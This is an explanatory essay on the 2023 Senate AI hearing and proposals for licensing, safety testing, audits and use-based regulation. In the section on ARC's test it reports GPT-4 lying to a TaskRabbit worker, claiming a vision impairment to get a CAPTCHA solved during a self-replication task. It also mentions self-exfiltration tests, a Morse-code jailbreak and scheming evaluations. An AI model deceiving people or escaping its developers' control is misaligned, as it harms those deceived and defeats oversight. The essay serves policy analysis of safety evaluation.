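OpenAI's internal practice already worked somewhat like this. In his written answers, Altman described a safety board that gave extra scrutiny to models likely to have much greater or more novel capabilities, often because of "significantly superior compute resources". The EU also considers both compute and capabilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a developer whose model is trained with more than 10²⁵ operations can contest the presumption of systemic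 risk by showing from the model's capabilities that it does not pose one. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise recommends using compute as an initial measure to identify models for closer evaluation. This is probably the most workable reading of Altman's proposal, with regulators using compute to select which developers must take the tests and the results to determine which of them need a license. This approach would still miss a dangerous model trained with little compute.

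### Regulatory capture

Welch, who strongly favoured an agency, asked the witnesses about its risks. Altman said it might slow American companies so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress", and it might impose requirements on small companies that only a large one could meet. Montgomery worried that a debate over a new agency would distract from holding companies responsible for the harm they were already doing.

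Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. This can happen without bribery, because the regulator needs information that the companies hold and hires people who have worked for them or hope to. The companies also track every detail of rules that the public barely notices. Marcus feared requirements that looked like action but were closer to "greenwashing", keeping out "the little players" and changing nothing else.

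Hawley said more bluntly that agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", and that this had been the country's history for a hundred years. He preferred to let people sue AI companies. Altman responded about lawsuits but did not address capture.

Altman's proposal partly addresses the risk of regulatory capture. Independent auditors would give the public a second opinion, and the prepared statement asked for "a broad range of experts and organizations" to help update the standards. That would make it harder for one company to write the rules alone, but it would also give the companies a permanent role in the process, and they would have more staff to send than anyone else. Marcus proposed bringing in scientists who did not work for the industry. Neither man discussed the usual protections against capture, such as limits on officials moving to industry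 jobs or funding that does not depend on the industry's goodwill.

However, Hawley's argument about capture does not show that Congress should not create an agency. If capture were a sufficient reason not to create one, it would also be a reason to close the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which he did not suggest. The argument is more useful for judging how an agency is designed, and the proposed agency did not yet have a design in May 2023.

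### An agency out of its depth

Blumenthal objected that the companies would know more than their regulators. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but that without resources, above all scientific expertise, "you guys will run circles around them". He said one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and he named the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission among the agencies with failures. He then moved on to a question about privacy, so Altman never replied.

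The objection applies most strongly to capability thresholds, the kind Altman preferred. Checking a compute threshold is mostly arithmetic, provided the developer reports its numbers honestly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the European nor the American rules included an independent technical way to verify those numbers. Checking a capability threshold requires people who can judge whether a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen and whether a company has tested it rigorously enough. In 2023, many of the people with that experience worked for the companies that would be applying for licenses.

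Altman could have answered that the agency would have few companies to watch, a point he made to Booker in another context. A small, well-paid staff can follow five developers more easily than five hundred. That is a fair reply as long as the number stays small, which again depends on where the licensing threshold is set and how often it is changed. But it does not show that Congress would pay for the staff. Minutes after Graham's questions, Coons had complained that existing regulators were short of money and legal powers, and Montgomery, whose proposal relied on them, agreed.

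### Protection for companies already ahead

Critics outside the hearing suspected that OpenAI proposed licensing to protect its market lead. Expensive rules can benefit a leading company, because it can afford them and its challengers may not be able to. Blumenthal similarly warned that rules can "enable the big guys to get bigger", although he did not accuse Altman of wanting this.

In answers to Ossoff, Welch and Booker, Altman said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. He said small companies, researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to use and modify, should be free to continue their work. GeekWire (2023) reported the hearing as a call for oversight of a small group of companies that included OpenAI. Pirate Wires (2023) described a regime that would ideally cover larger companies but not smaller, open-source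 ones.

Altman's exemption depends on what a model can do, not on who made it. A ten-person start-up or an open-source project would need a license if its model crossed the threshold. Altman also told Welch that someone could "still cause great harm with a smaller model" and that small developers would have to comply with some rules. As training becomes more efficient, more small developers would cross any fixed capability threshold, and the exemption would cover fewer of them. Open-source developers would be in the worst position, because they cannot monitor how people use a published model or recall it.

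The critics' argument about cost is weaker. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, so anyone who can build a frontier model can presumably pay for lawyers and auditors. Delay is a more serious worry. If an agency took six months to review each application, OpenAI could keep selling GPT-4, which needed no license, while a challenger with a better model waited for permission to release it.

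On the other hand, the licensing proposal in Altman's written answers would help companies that were only catching up, because it covers models likely to be more capable than those "previously shown to be safe". If GPT-4 counted as safe, a rival could match it without a license, and OpenAI's own next model would be among the first to need one. Altman did not say who would decide that a model had been shown to be safe. He listed the definition of the covered models and the protection of smaller firms as open questions, five weeks after Ossoff had asked him about the definition and Welch had discussed smaller firms with him.

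## Safety standards, tests and independent audits

If a license depends on a model being safe, someone has to decide how to judge its safety. Altman's other two proposals to Kennedy were the start of a method. He suggested safety standards that models would be tested against, and independent audits of the results.

### How the tests would work

Under Altman's proposal, an agency would first write the safety standards. Each new model would then face "specific tests that a model has to pass" before release, and experts from outside the company would certify the results. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, he wanted experts who could say whether a model met the stated thresholds and "these percentages of performance on question X or Y".

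Altman wanted the standards to focus on dangerous capability evaluations. These measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to get harm out of it, which may be very different from how it behaves in ordinary use. Testers choose a type of harm, break it into smaller tasks, give the model suitable tools and see how far it gets. Altman gave Kennedy the example of testing whether a model can "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself out of its developer's computers and keep running somewhere else. He later named two capabilities to Ossoff as thresholds for needing a license, persuasion and help with novel biological agents. An agency would have to test for those too in order to apply the thresholds.

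He was less consistent about when the tests should happen. He told Kennedy that a model should pass before release, but he told Hawley near the end that it should pass safety standards "before training", when there is no model to test. He may have misspoken, or he may have meant that results from one model should decide whether a developer can train the next. The timing matters most for self-replication, because a model that could escape might do so from the developer's computers before its release.

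### What OpenAI did before releasing GPT-4

Altman offered GPT-4 as evidence that a company could do this kind of testing. In his prepared statement, he said OpenAI had spent more than six months evaluating, testing and improving the model before releasing it to the public. This work included red teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its faults. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company started recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training, and eventually engaged more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity, chemistry, nuclear risk and law. OpenAI chose the experts itself, and acknowledged that they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its way of finding them probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies were already thinking about.

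Some of these experts compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines on questions about unconventional weapons. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. But many of its answers were too vague to use, longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes, and the red teamers could not get it to engineer new biochemical substances. Nobody had written a standard for deciding whether GPT-4 had passed. An official worried only about novel agents would probably say it had, while one worried about any help to an amateur might say it had not.

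Much of the testing also used earlier versions of the model. OpenAI dated its internal adversarial testing of the launch version to 10 March 2023, four days before release, although it had tested several similar versions in the months before.

### What the percentages measure

In his prepared statement, Altman said that GPT-4 refuses more than 99 per cent of requests for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, and that it is 82 per cent less likely to respond to such requests than its predecessor, GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *GPT-4* product page attributes the 82 per cent figure to "our internal evaluations". The statement cites the system card for the 99 per cent figure, but the text of the cited pages does not contain that number, so OpenAI may have read it off a chart.

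To measure refusals, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw out hate speech, advice on self-harm and other forbidden material. It then used human reviewers and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to find which of the model's replies broke the rules.

The 82 per cent reduction is relative to GPT-3.5's response rate. If both figures come from the same prompts, GPT-4 responded less than 1 per cent of the time, which was 18 per cent of GPT-3.5's rate.

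GPT-3.5's response rate < 1% ÷ (1 − 0.82) ≈ 5.6%

On that assumption, the older model already refused more than 94 per cent of the time. The improvement is still large, but it starts from a higher point than "82 per cent less likely" suggests. A failure rate just under 1 per cent would still mean almost 10,000 forbidden answers per million such requests.

Figures like these are useful for comparing two versions of a model on the same prompts, which is one reason OpenAI gave for building the evaluations. They are much weaker evidence that a model is safe, because OpenAI wrote the prompts, set the rules for a correct answer and marked the results, and outsiders could not repeat the tests without the prompts. The rules also did not closely match what was dangerous. Altman told Hirono that GPT-4 refused all adult content, although he did not think it inherently harmful, because OpenAI could not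 reliably separate out the harmful part.

A model that refused every request would score 100 per cent. OpenAI knew this and rewarded GPT-4 in training for answering requests known to be safe, but neither figure shows how many harmless requests it still refused. Outsiders could more easily check another result in the card because it used a public collection of 100,000 sentence fragments from the web. GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

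OpenAI was more cautious in the card than Altman was at the hearing. It described its safeguards as limited and "brittle in some cases", and said that training had not fully solved jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. A later edition credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with discovering that GPT-4 sometimes accepted image requests in Morse code that it refused in English. OpenAI also wrote in the card that it had designed and tested its safeguards mainly in English and had not robustly tested them in other languages, which qualifies the answer Altman gave Padilla about those languages.

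### The Alignment Research Center's test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit to which OpenAI gave early access, ran the test closest to Altman's example. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and pass work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this system, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to stop.

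The tasks included running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiring people online for small jobs. In one case, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had the model reason out loud, and its reasoning was that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

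That exchange is alarming, but it was one step in a much longer task, and ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating on their own. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune the model and test the final version before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about the launched model, but it released GPT-4 before that work was done.

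ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, did a fuller study of whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). The team's announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, supports the early finding. Casual users seemed highly unlikely to bring the tested versions of GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude close to these abilities without fine-tuning.

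The team also found that results depended heavily on the prompts and software around the model, and that fine-tuning a model for unrelated purposes could make it significantly better at these tasks. This makes a simple pass-or-fail test difficult for regulators, because a model may fail at a dangerous task only because the testers did not try hard enough, and a result from March may not hold after an update in June.

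### Kennedy's list

At the hearing, Altman offered Kennedy's office "a long other list" of things to test for. Kennedy asked him to send it, and Altman agreed. Kennedy later asked in writing for a list of the dangerous capability evaluations OpenAI used and a specific list of the tests a model had to pass before release.

For the first, Altman enclosed the system card and pointed to a page listing twelve risks OpenAI had explored, from hallucinations and cybersecurity to economic impacts and users' overreliance on the model. The card describes how OpenAI investigated many of these risks, but the list only names subjects and gives no passing scores.

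Altman did not send the second list. Instead, he described OpenAI's review process. The safety board examines only models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, though other models may still undergo a range of evaluations. OpenAI "sometimes" sets a numerical target, such as refusing a certain percentage of requests in a risk category or performing about equally well on different types of input. At other times it judges whether its understanding of the risks has "converged" to a reasonably stable point.

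That kind of judgement has some merit. If experts keep attacking a model and stop finding new kinds of problems, that is useful evidence, and a company that only had to pass a fixed list of tests might not look for problems beyond it. But this is very different from percentages on question X or Y, and it would be hard to audit. An outside expert can check whether a model refused 99 per cent of a set of prompts, but to check whether a company has learned enough about a risk, they would have to repeat much of its work and then judge for themselves what is enough.

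Altman told Coons that during the months of work on GPT-4, OpenAI was "deciding also what the standards were going to be". He was therefore asking the government to require something that OpenAI did not fully have itself. He came close to admitting this in his written reply, which was plainer than what he told Kennedy in May and described standardised evaluations as a subject of active research at OpenAI and other leading companies.

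### Had anyone audited OpenAI?

In his spoken opening statement, Altman said that before releasing any new system OpenAI "engages external experts for detailed reviews and independent audits". In the equivalent sentence of his prepared statement, OpenAI engages them "for feedback", with no mention of audits.

Marcus had written nearly the opposite in his prepared statement. He quoted OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published that February, in which the company said it was important for efforts like its own to "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems". Marcus wrote that, to his knowledge, OpenAI had not yet done so. He left this out when he spoke, and said he was glad Altman had mentioned evaluation before release. The senators never heard the two claims together, and nobody asked Altman to name an auditor.

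If an audit means an outside check against stated standards, Marcus was right. The best evidence against him is ARC's work, because ARC was a separate organisation and tested for a specific danger. But ARC did not have the released model, had no agreed standard to check against, and could not delay the launch. OpenAI decided what access it got. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, had previously worked at OpenAI. That does not discredit the test, but a formal audit regime would require him to disclose it. Altman's prepared statement called the work a "preliminary model evaluation", which is more accurate than "audit". OpenAI did have audit reports that customers could read, but they covered its security controls, not how its models behaved.

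OpenAI was also free to ignore what outsiders told it. It had recruited expert forecasters to predict whether releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race among AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce that risk, but OpenAI did not wait. It may have had good reasons. Under Altman's proposal, however, a bad enough result would have stopped the release regardless of the company's view.

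He did not say who would choose the auditors or pay them. An auditor that a developer hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Discussing copyright in his written answers, Marcus wanted government inspectors to be able to ask what was in a model's training data, with the companies covering the cost. Safety audits could work the same way, with developers paying for them but having no say in who does them.

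### Nutrition labels and memorised answers

Blumenthal first asked about a less restrictive use of testing, which was whether independent labs should provide scorecards and something like nutrition labels to tell people whether they could trust a model's output and what had gone into it. He wanted companies to compete on accuracy. He cited as a precedent a test of facial recognition software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and said it gave useful information about the systems' abilities and flaws.

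Altman called this a great idea and said both companies and independent bodies should publish results. He thought users were already fairly good at spotting where a model was likely to be wrong, but he worried that they would check less as the models improved.

A label leaves the decision to the customer. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gets history dates wrong, because the person harmed is usually the one who chose it. A label would do little about a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the victims would not be the people who read it. Labels could therefore supplement Altman's tests but not replace them.

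Marcus also wanted labels but raised a technical problem with the scores on them. A model's training text may include the questions and answers from the tests later used to measure its accuracy. The model can then score highly by reproducing what it has seen, and the score gives little idea of how it will do on new questions. Marcus said the biggest scientific challenge in understanding models was how they generalise, meaning what they memorise and what new things they can do. OpenAI had not disclosed what GPT-4 was trained on, so outsiders could not check whether its training data overlapped with the tests.

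Developers could show testers the training data, or testers could write new questions and keep them secret. Secret questions are easier to arrange, but the public then has to trust the tester, and any developer that logs what testers send to its model will have the questions after the first test.

The objection is much weaker for dangerous capability evaluations, because a model that has memorised how to do something dangerous can still tell people how to do it. The more serious error in these evaluations is underestimating what a model can do because of the limits METR's team described.

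### Testing and audits by late 2026

Since the hearing, governments have built some of the expertise these proposals needed. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, the American one inside NIST. In 2025, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In its report for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI listed both institutes among its outside testers, along with the evaluators METR and Apollo Research. METR tested OpenAI's o1 model on autonomy and AI research tasks, and Apollo tested it for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend.

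This is much more outside scrutiny than GPT-4 had. But OpenAI reports the findings "where possible and relevant", so it still has considerable influence over what the public learns. No federal statute requires developers to pass such tests. OpenAI has called on Congress to create "common testing and independent-assessment requirements" for a few well-resourced laboratories, which is close to what Altman asked for in 2023.

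States have gone further than Congress. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) from The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will begin almost five years after the hearing. An annual audit of a company also differs from Altman's proposal that experts certify each model before release, because a developer can release several models in a year.

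OpenAI set out its own standards seven months after the hearing, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). The framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Autonomy included self-replication, so the framework covered all three capabilities Altman had named to the senators.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, no longer tracks persuasion. OpenAI could drop it without asking anyone because the standard was its own. The company said it would handle that risk in other ways, such as by prohibiting the use of its tools for political campaigning and investigating misuse. It also moved self-replication to a list of subjects for further research. Of Altman's three examples, only help with biological weapons remained a tracked category.

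## IBM's proposal to regulate uses of AI

Montgomery wanted Congress to base its rules on how customers planned to use a model, an approach called precision regulation. Altman's tests would apply to a powerful model regardless of its intended use.

### Wrenches and airplanes

In her prepared statement, Montgomery compared AI to a wrench, which people can use to assemble a desk or build an airplane. The rules for airplanes are much stricter than those for desks, but they don't regulate the wrenches. She left the comparison out when she spoke and said only that AI was "just a tool".

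Her proposal had four parts. Congress would set different rules for different risks, with the strictest for the most dangerous uses. It would define high-risk uses, so that companies knew in advance which rules applied to them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses, they would also have to carry out impact assessments, which are studies of how a system performs on tests for bias and how else it could affect the public.

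A company would have to attest that it had done an impact assessment, but Montgomery did not ask for an outsider to check it. The assessment is therefore a weaker safeguard than the independent audit Altman proposed, although it would cover many more products.

The disclosure rule was slightly stronger in Montgomery's spoken testimony than in her prepared statement. She told the senators that consumers should know "that they have recourse to engage with a real person", which implies that a person is available. The prepared statement says they should know "whether" they have that recourse, so a company could comply by telling them it offered none. The prepared statement also asked for developers to disclose how a model performs and what data they trained it on. Because that duty falls on developers, IBM was also proposing some regulation of the technology itself. Montgomery left this requirement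 out of her spoken list but included it when Kennedy asked what she meant by transparency.

She also wanted companies that develop or use AI to appoint a lead AI ethics official and set up an ethics board. They "must have (or be required to have)" strong internal governance, she wrote, which leaves open whether Congress should require this by law. IBM had done both, and she said its board had been central to the decision to withdraw the company's general-purpose facial recognition products. That is good evidence that a board can lead a company to give something up. But companies choose their own boards, and a less scrupulous company could appoint members who never object.

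### A proposal from before ChatGPT

Montgomery correctly told Durbin that IBM had been asking for precision regulation for years. Ryan Hagemann and Jean-Marc Leclerc, who ran the company's policy lab, set out the idea in IBM's *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Brody and Carville (2020) described it in *The next frontier in tech policy* as an attempt to get businesses to help the government develop rules against bias.

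Hagemann and Leclerc distinguished between providers, which contribute research and tools, and owners, which train, operate or control the models in commercial use. A company could be both. Each would first quickly assess the potential for harm, based on the system's intended use, its users, how much they would rely on it and how much it did without human involvement. That might be enough for a low-risk system, but for a high-risk one the company would do a detailed assessment, keep the records for a minimum period and make them auditable.

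Hagemann and Leclerc had thought companies could test for bias by following agreed standards, without new AI-specific requirements, and had suggested giving companies that did so some protection from liability. By 2023, IBM wanted the law to do more, and Montgomery asked Congress to require the tests.

However, Montgomery's four-part proposal left out one of the 2020 demands, that a system making important decisions about people should be able to explain how it reached them. She mentioned "explainability" to Kennedy but did not say what it would involve. A large language model would have trouble meeting that demand, for the same reason that ChatGPT's explanation to Blumenthal was unreliable.

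### One model, two jobs

Montgomery contrasted a chatbot that recommends restaurants with a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or employment. A travel website could use a language model to recommend restaurants, and a bank could use the same model to help decide credit applications. Lenders have already used some form of AI in credit underwriting and mortgage applications for years, according to Brookings' *Recommendations for responsible use of AI in financial services* (2025).

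Montgomery wrote that one could assess risk "in part" by considering the magnitude and likelihood of a potential harm. She gave no formula, but a common approach is to multiply the two.

Expected harm = likelihood × magnitude

As an invented example, suppose one restaurant recommendation in 20 is bad and wastes $50, while one credit decision in 100 wrongly refuses a loan and costs the applicant $10,000.

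Restaurants: 1/20 × $50 = $2.50 per recommendation

Credit: 1/100 × $10,000 = $100 per decision

The bank's system makes errors a fifth as often, but its expected harm is 40 times greater. Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show who is harmed. If nearly all the wrongful refusals went to applicants of one race, the expected harm would still be $100 per decision. A bias test could reveal that disparity.

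Combining Montgomery's proposal with the more detailed 2020 paper gives roughly the following duties.

| Duty | Restaurant recommendations | Credit decisions | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the model's training data and performance | Yes | Yes | The model's developer |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Yes | Yes | The website or the bank |
| Assess the risk at the start | Briefly | In detail, with records | The developer and the website or bank |
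| Do an impact assessment, with bias tests | No | Yes | Probably the bank |
| Monitor and retest the system | No | Yes | The bank |
| Appoint an ethics official and board | Yes | Yes | All three companies |

Montgomery said only that "companies" should do impact assessments. Here that probably means the bank, because in her written answers of 5 June she wanted rules to target whoever was best equipped to fix a problem. The bank can find out whether the system refuses similar applicants from different groups at different rates, but because it did not build the model, it may need the developer's help to find out why.

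The bank also has to decide which risks to test for. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025) found that published lists of AI risks range from ten entries to thousands, and that there was much research on tests but relatively little on how to identify the risks that matter for a particular use. Precision regulation depends on that step, which researchers were still working out two years after the hearing.

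### Graham asks for a yes or no

After getting Altman and Marcus to agree to a new agency, Graham turned to Montgomery. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, she said she "would have some nuances" and wanted to build on what was already in place. Graham objected that no agency was working. Montgomery agreed that none regulated the technology, but when he asked whether there should be one, she said, "I don't think so." Graham replied, "So, IBM says we don't need an agency."

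He then asked whether a company should need a license to produce one of these tools. She began to explain what IBM wanted to regulate, but he told her it was a simple question. "Some of them, potentially, yes," she said. She started to add that Congress needed to define the risks, but he moved on to Section 230.

This was a bigger concession than it sounded. Precision regulation could easily include licenses for certain uses, just as a bank needs a charter. But Graham had asked about a license to produce the tool, as Altman was proposing. Montgomery's remark about defining risks suggests she was thinking of dangerous uses, but Graham did not give her time to say so.

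He said he could not understand how anyone could do without an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Montgomery agreed that AI was transformative. Although she did not make the comparison, electricity was transformative too, and the law deals separately with power stations, house wiring and appliances.

### Existing regulators and their budgets

Montgomery returned to the subject unprompted with Coons. She did not want to slow down regulation of "real risks right now", and said existing regulators had made clear that they could act in their own fields. When Coons objected that they lacked money and legal powers, she said "Absolutely" and then "Correct". This weakened her argument about speed, because a regulator that needs more money and a new statute also has to wait for Congress.

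She answered him more fully the following week in *Why a single AI regulator just won't work*, published in The Hill. She wrote that Congress should focus on "making every agency an AI agency". Congress would give existing agencies the resources to hire AI experts and the power to work with businesses and universities. A new AI Center of Competence would advise the agencies but would not regulate. She suggested putting it under the White House science office or the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying.

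Montgomery's example was the Federal Railroad Administration, which knows the railroad industry better than a new AI agency would. But the new agency would presumably know more about AI, and each would have to hire people with the expertise it lacked. She also warned that a new agency would face the same tight budgets as existing regulators, but this is just as much a reason to worry about relying on existing regulators. Her stronger point was that a new agency would take years to create.

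In her answers for the record, Montgomery added a way to find gaps in regulation, meaning areas where AI could directly harm consumers and existing regulators could not effectively remedy that harm. This is IBM's best reply to Coons, although she did not say who would look for the gaps or fill them. She also asked for federal law to override state laws on the same concerns, and for agencies, not private litigants, to enforce the rules.

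### Booker's cars and a partial concession

Booker, whose parents both worked for IBM, doubted that anyone could list the highest-risk uses in advance, saying "We don't know all of them." He pointed out that several federal agencies regulate cars, and asked whether Montgomery could imagine the need for a nimble agency to monitor AI. "Oh, absolutely. Yes," she said, though she had earlier told Graham that she did not think there should be an agency.

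Booker then asked Montgomery whether she would encourage Congress to work out "the right tailored agency". She said she would encourage Congress to understand the technology and have the skills and resources to regulate its uses. She ended with "So, yes", but the rest of her answer described a better-equipped government, which need not include a new agency. In The Hill, she later took back most of whatever she had conceded.

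The car comparison partly supports her position. Cars have several regulators with different jobs, and in The Hill she named one of them, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, as the right body to regulate AI in self-driving systems. But that agency also sets safety standards for the car itself, which apply regardless of where it will be driven.

Booker's doubt about the list was serious because the second part of IBM's proposal depends on it. Montgomery gave examples of high-risk uses, such as credit, hiring and law enforcement, but had trouble when senators asked for rules. When Kennedy asked for specific reforms, she mentioned that the EU's AI Act would outlaw some uses. He asked whether she meant that Congress should pass a law allowing AI for some uses and not others. She replied, "We need to define the highest-risk uses of AI," though he was more or less asking her to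 define them. When Blumenthal later asked which areas needed a ban or especially strict rules, she named misinformation, a kind of output that a chatbot can produce in almost any use.

### Hirono's joke

Hirono raised a problem with regulating AI by its uses. Someone can ask an AI tool for a funny joke, she said, and then ask the same tool for something like election fraud. She did not know how Montgomery's approach would distinguish between them, and thought Congress would probably need to do "a heck of a lot more". She was running out of time and finished without letting Montgomery reply.

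Montgomery came closest to replying a few minutes later, when Padilla asked about other kinds of AI. She said generative systems were creating new issues that "absolutely need to be studied", then returned to her case for regulating AI where it touches people. In her prepared statement she was firmer, calling it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications because doing so would arbitrarily hinder innovation. In IBM's *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, which covers models that can serve as the basis for many different products, she and two colleagues again wanted policymakers to focus on deployers, the companies that put AI systems to use.

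None of this answers Hirono, because the company behind a general chatbot has not chosen a use that it could assess, as the bank in the credit example has. The chatbot's users choose a use with each request, and the company finds out afterwards, if at all. Congress could treat "general chatbot" as a high-risk use in its own right, with duties based on the worst things people are likely to do with it, but it would then be regulating the model by its capabilities, which is close to what Altman wanted.

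### The best case on each side

IBM's view is strongest where good laws already exist. Whatever software it uses, a US lender may not turn someone down because of race or sex and must give reasons for a refusal, and regulators can enforce these rules now. Montgomery told Hawley that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is responsible "regardless of whether they used a tool or a human".

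Rules like these also keep working as the technology changes. A ban on discriminatory lending applies to a paper scorecard, a small statistical program and GPT-4, and lawmakers don't have to revise it when training gets cheaper. A compute threshold would not cover the small program, even if it unfairly refused loans to more people than any chatbot did.

The case against IBM's view is that some dangers have no deployer to regulate. A person using a chatbot to help make a pathogen would ignore a requirement to file an impact assessment. Other dangers arise before deployment, such as theft of the model or the self-replication that Altman wanted to test for. Regulating uses is also a slow way to fix a fault in a model that a thousand companies have built on, since each company would have to find the fault separately. *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, an article in Tech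 Policy Press by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, argued for mandatory safety standards for developers of general-purpose models and for regulators with enough authority and resources to enforce them.

These arguments are mostly about different harms, so Congress could accept both. Montgomery's proposal deals with a biased lending system much better than Altman's, but it does almost nothing about a stolen model. She was right that rules on models could hinder innovation, but that drawback has to be weighed against the benefits of each rule and is not a decisive objection to all of them.

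### IBM's commercial interest

IBM's customers are businesses that usually know what they want AI to do, so a scheme based on known uses fits IBM's market far better than OpenAI's. For example, an IBM executive testified that financial firms were using "IBM-enabled chatbots" for customer service, according to PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking's AI Promise and Pitfalls*. In that arrangement, many of the duties in IBM's proposal would fall on the financial firm. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, acknowledged in *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* that the company would face legal risk under the rules he supported. He said the risk was limited, partly because IBM mainly built models for other companies.

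IBM also sells products that help with compliance. In an essay on AI policy, Krishna promoted the company's watsonx platform as a way to govern a model from data collection to monitoring after release. A law requiring impact assessments and retesting would give customers another reason to buy it.

Montgomery wrote in The Hill that her objections to a single regulator did not come from "corporate self-interest". But they closely matched IBM's interests, as Altman's proposed exemption for existing models matched OpenAI's. This overlap is a reason to check the arguments carefully, but the one about existing lending law is sound regardless of who makes it.

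### Europe adopts both kinds of rule

When Coons asked Montgomery whether the EU was going in the right direction, she said the conception of its AI Act was "very consistent with this concept of precision regulation". That fairly described the European Commission's original 2021 proposal, which banned a few uses, put strict duties on high-risk ones, required disclosure for systems such as chatbots and left most others alone. IBM's scheme gives nearly the same results as the proposal, which classed assessing a person's creditworthiness as high-risk but would mainly have required a chatbot that recommended restaurants to disclose that it was a machine.

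The European Parliament's draft already went further than regulating uses, and the final AI Act of 2024 kept the categories of use and added a second set of rules for general-purpose models. Developers generally have to document these models, publish a summary of their training data and give useful information to the businesses that build on them. Developers whose models cross the Act's compute threshold normally also have to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

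In the credit example, this means the bank has duties as the lender and the developer has duties for what it built. The developer has to give the bank some of the information it would otherwise lack. Someone also has to check the most powerful models for dangerous abilities before any customer has chosen a use, which Montgomery's proposal did not require.

### IBM's position since 2023

IBM soon became firmer about licenses than Montgomery had been with Graham. In his essay, Krishna opposed any AI licensing regime, saying it would raise costs, hurt smaller and open-source developers and risk regulatory capture. IBM was still saying this in April 2025, according to the Daily Tribune (2025), a Philippine newspaper. Krishna argued that governments had never licensed the invention of new computer chips and instead regulated when, where and how people used them. This is only partly right. US export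 controls govern where AI chips go, but since 2022 whether they apply has depended partly on a chip's technical performance.

IBM again argued for precision regulation in the Senate in July 2025, in *Testimony of David Cox* (Cox, 2025). Cox, IBM's vice president for AI models, told a Banking subcommittee that a model summarizing companies' financial filings needs different rules from one that trades on its own. He wanted to use existing regulators and to let businesses find out what data had gone into a model. He did not repeat Montgomery's call for mandatory impact assessments, and he listed industry adopting AI too slowly among the biggest risks.

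Cox instead compared large language models to "an AI Swiss Army knife", because a business could put one to a new use with little or no extra training. This comparison is more accurate than the wrench, and it makes Hirono's question harder to avoid. Cox's wording was also softer than Montgomery's. She had opposed "regulating the technology itself", while he recommended regulating the application of AI, "not just the technology". He may not have intended the difference, since none of his recommendations would have restricted what a developer could build.

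By October 2025, IBM's public requests seemed more modest. In Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025), Krishna said, when asked which AI regulations the federal government should impose, that existing laws on fraud and consumer protection already covered a great deal of misuse. He regretted that Congress had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. Montgomery had also wanted federal law to override state laws, but as part of a package that included new federal duties.

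Other makers of business software were becoming more open to rules for models. BSA (2026), a trade group in which Leclerc had chaired a policy committee, suggested that Congress could require developers of frontier models to write safety frameworks and disclose information about them. It described this as one part of AI policy.

Krishna accepted some government review of models in May 2026, when the government was examining models from companies including Google and Microsoft for national security risks. Such reviews examine a model regardless of how customers plan to use it. In Fox Business' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find 'Goldilocks' middle ground*, he praised bank regulators for regulating uses of AI instead of treating it as a different technology. But he also said that security reviews would serve everybody well if officials finished them within "a few days or a few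 weeks".

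## Gary Marcus's proposal for independent oversight

Under IBM's proposal, a company would study the effects of its own AI system and attest that it had done so. Marcus did not think the public should have to take a company's word. He told the senators that the big technology companies' preferred plan "boils down to 'Trust us'" and asked why anyone should, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

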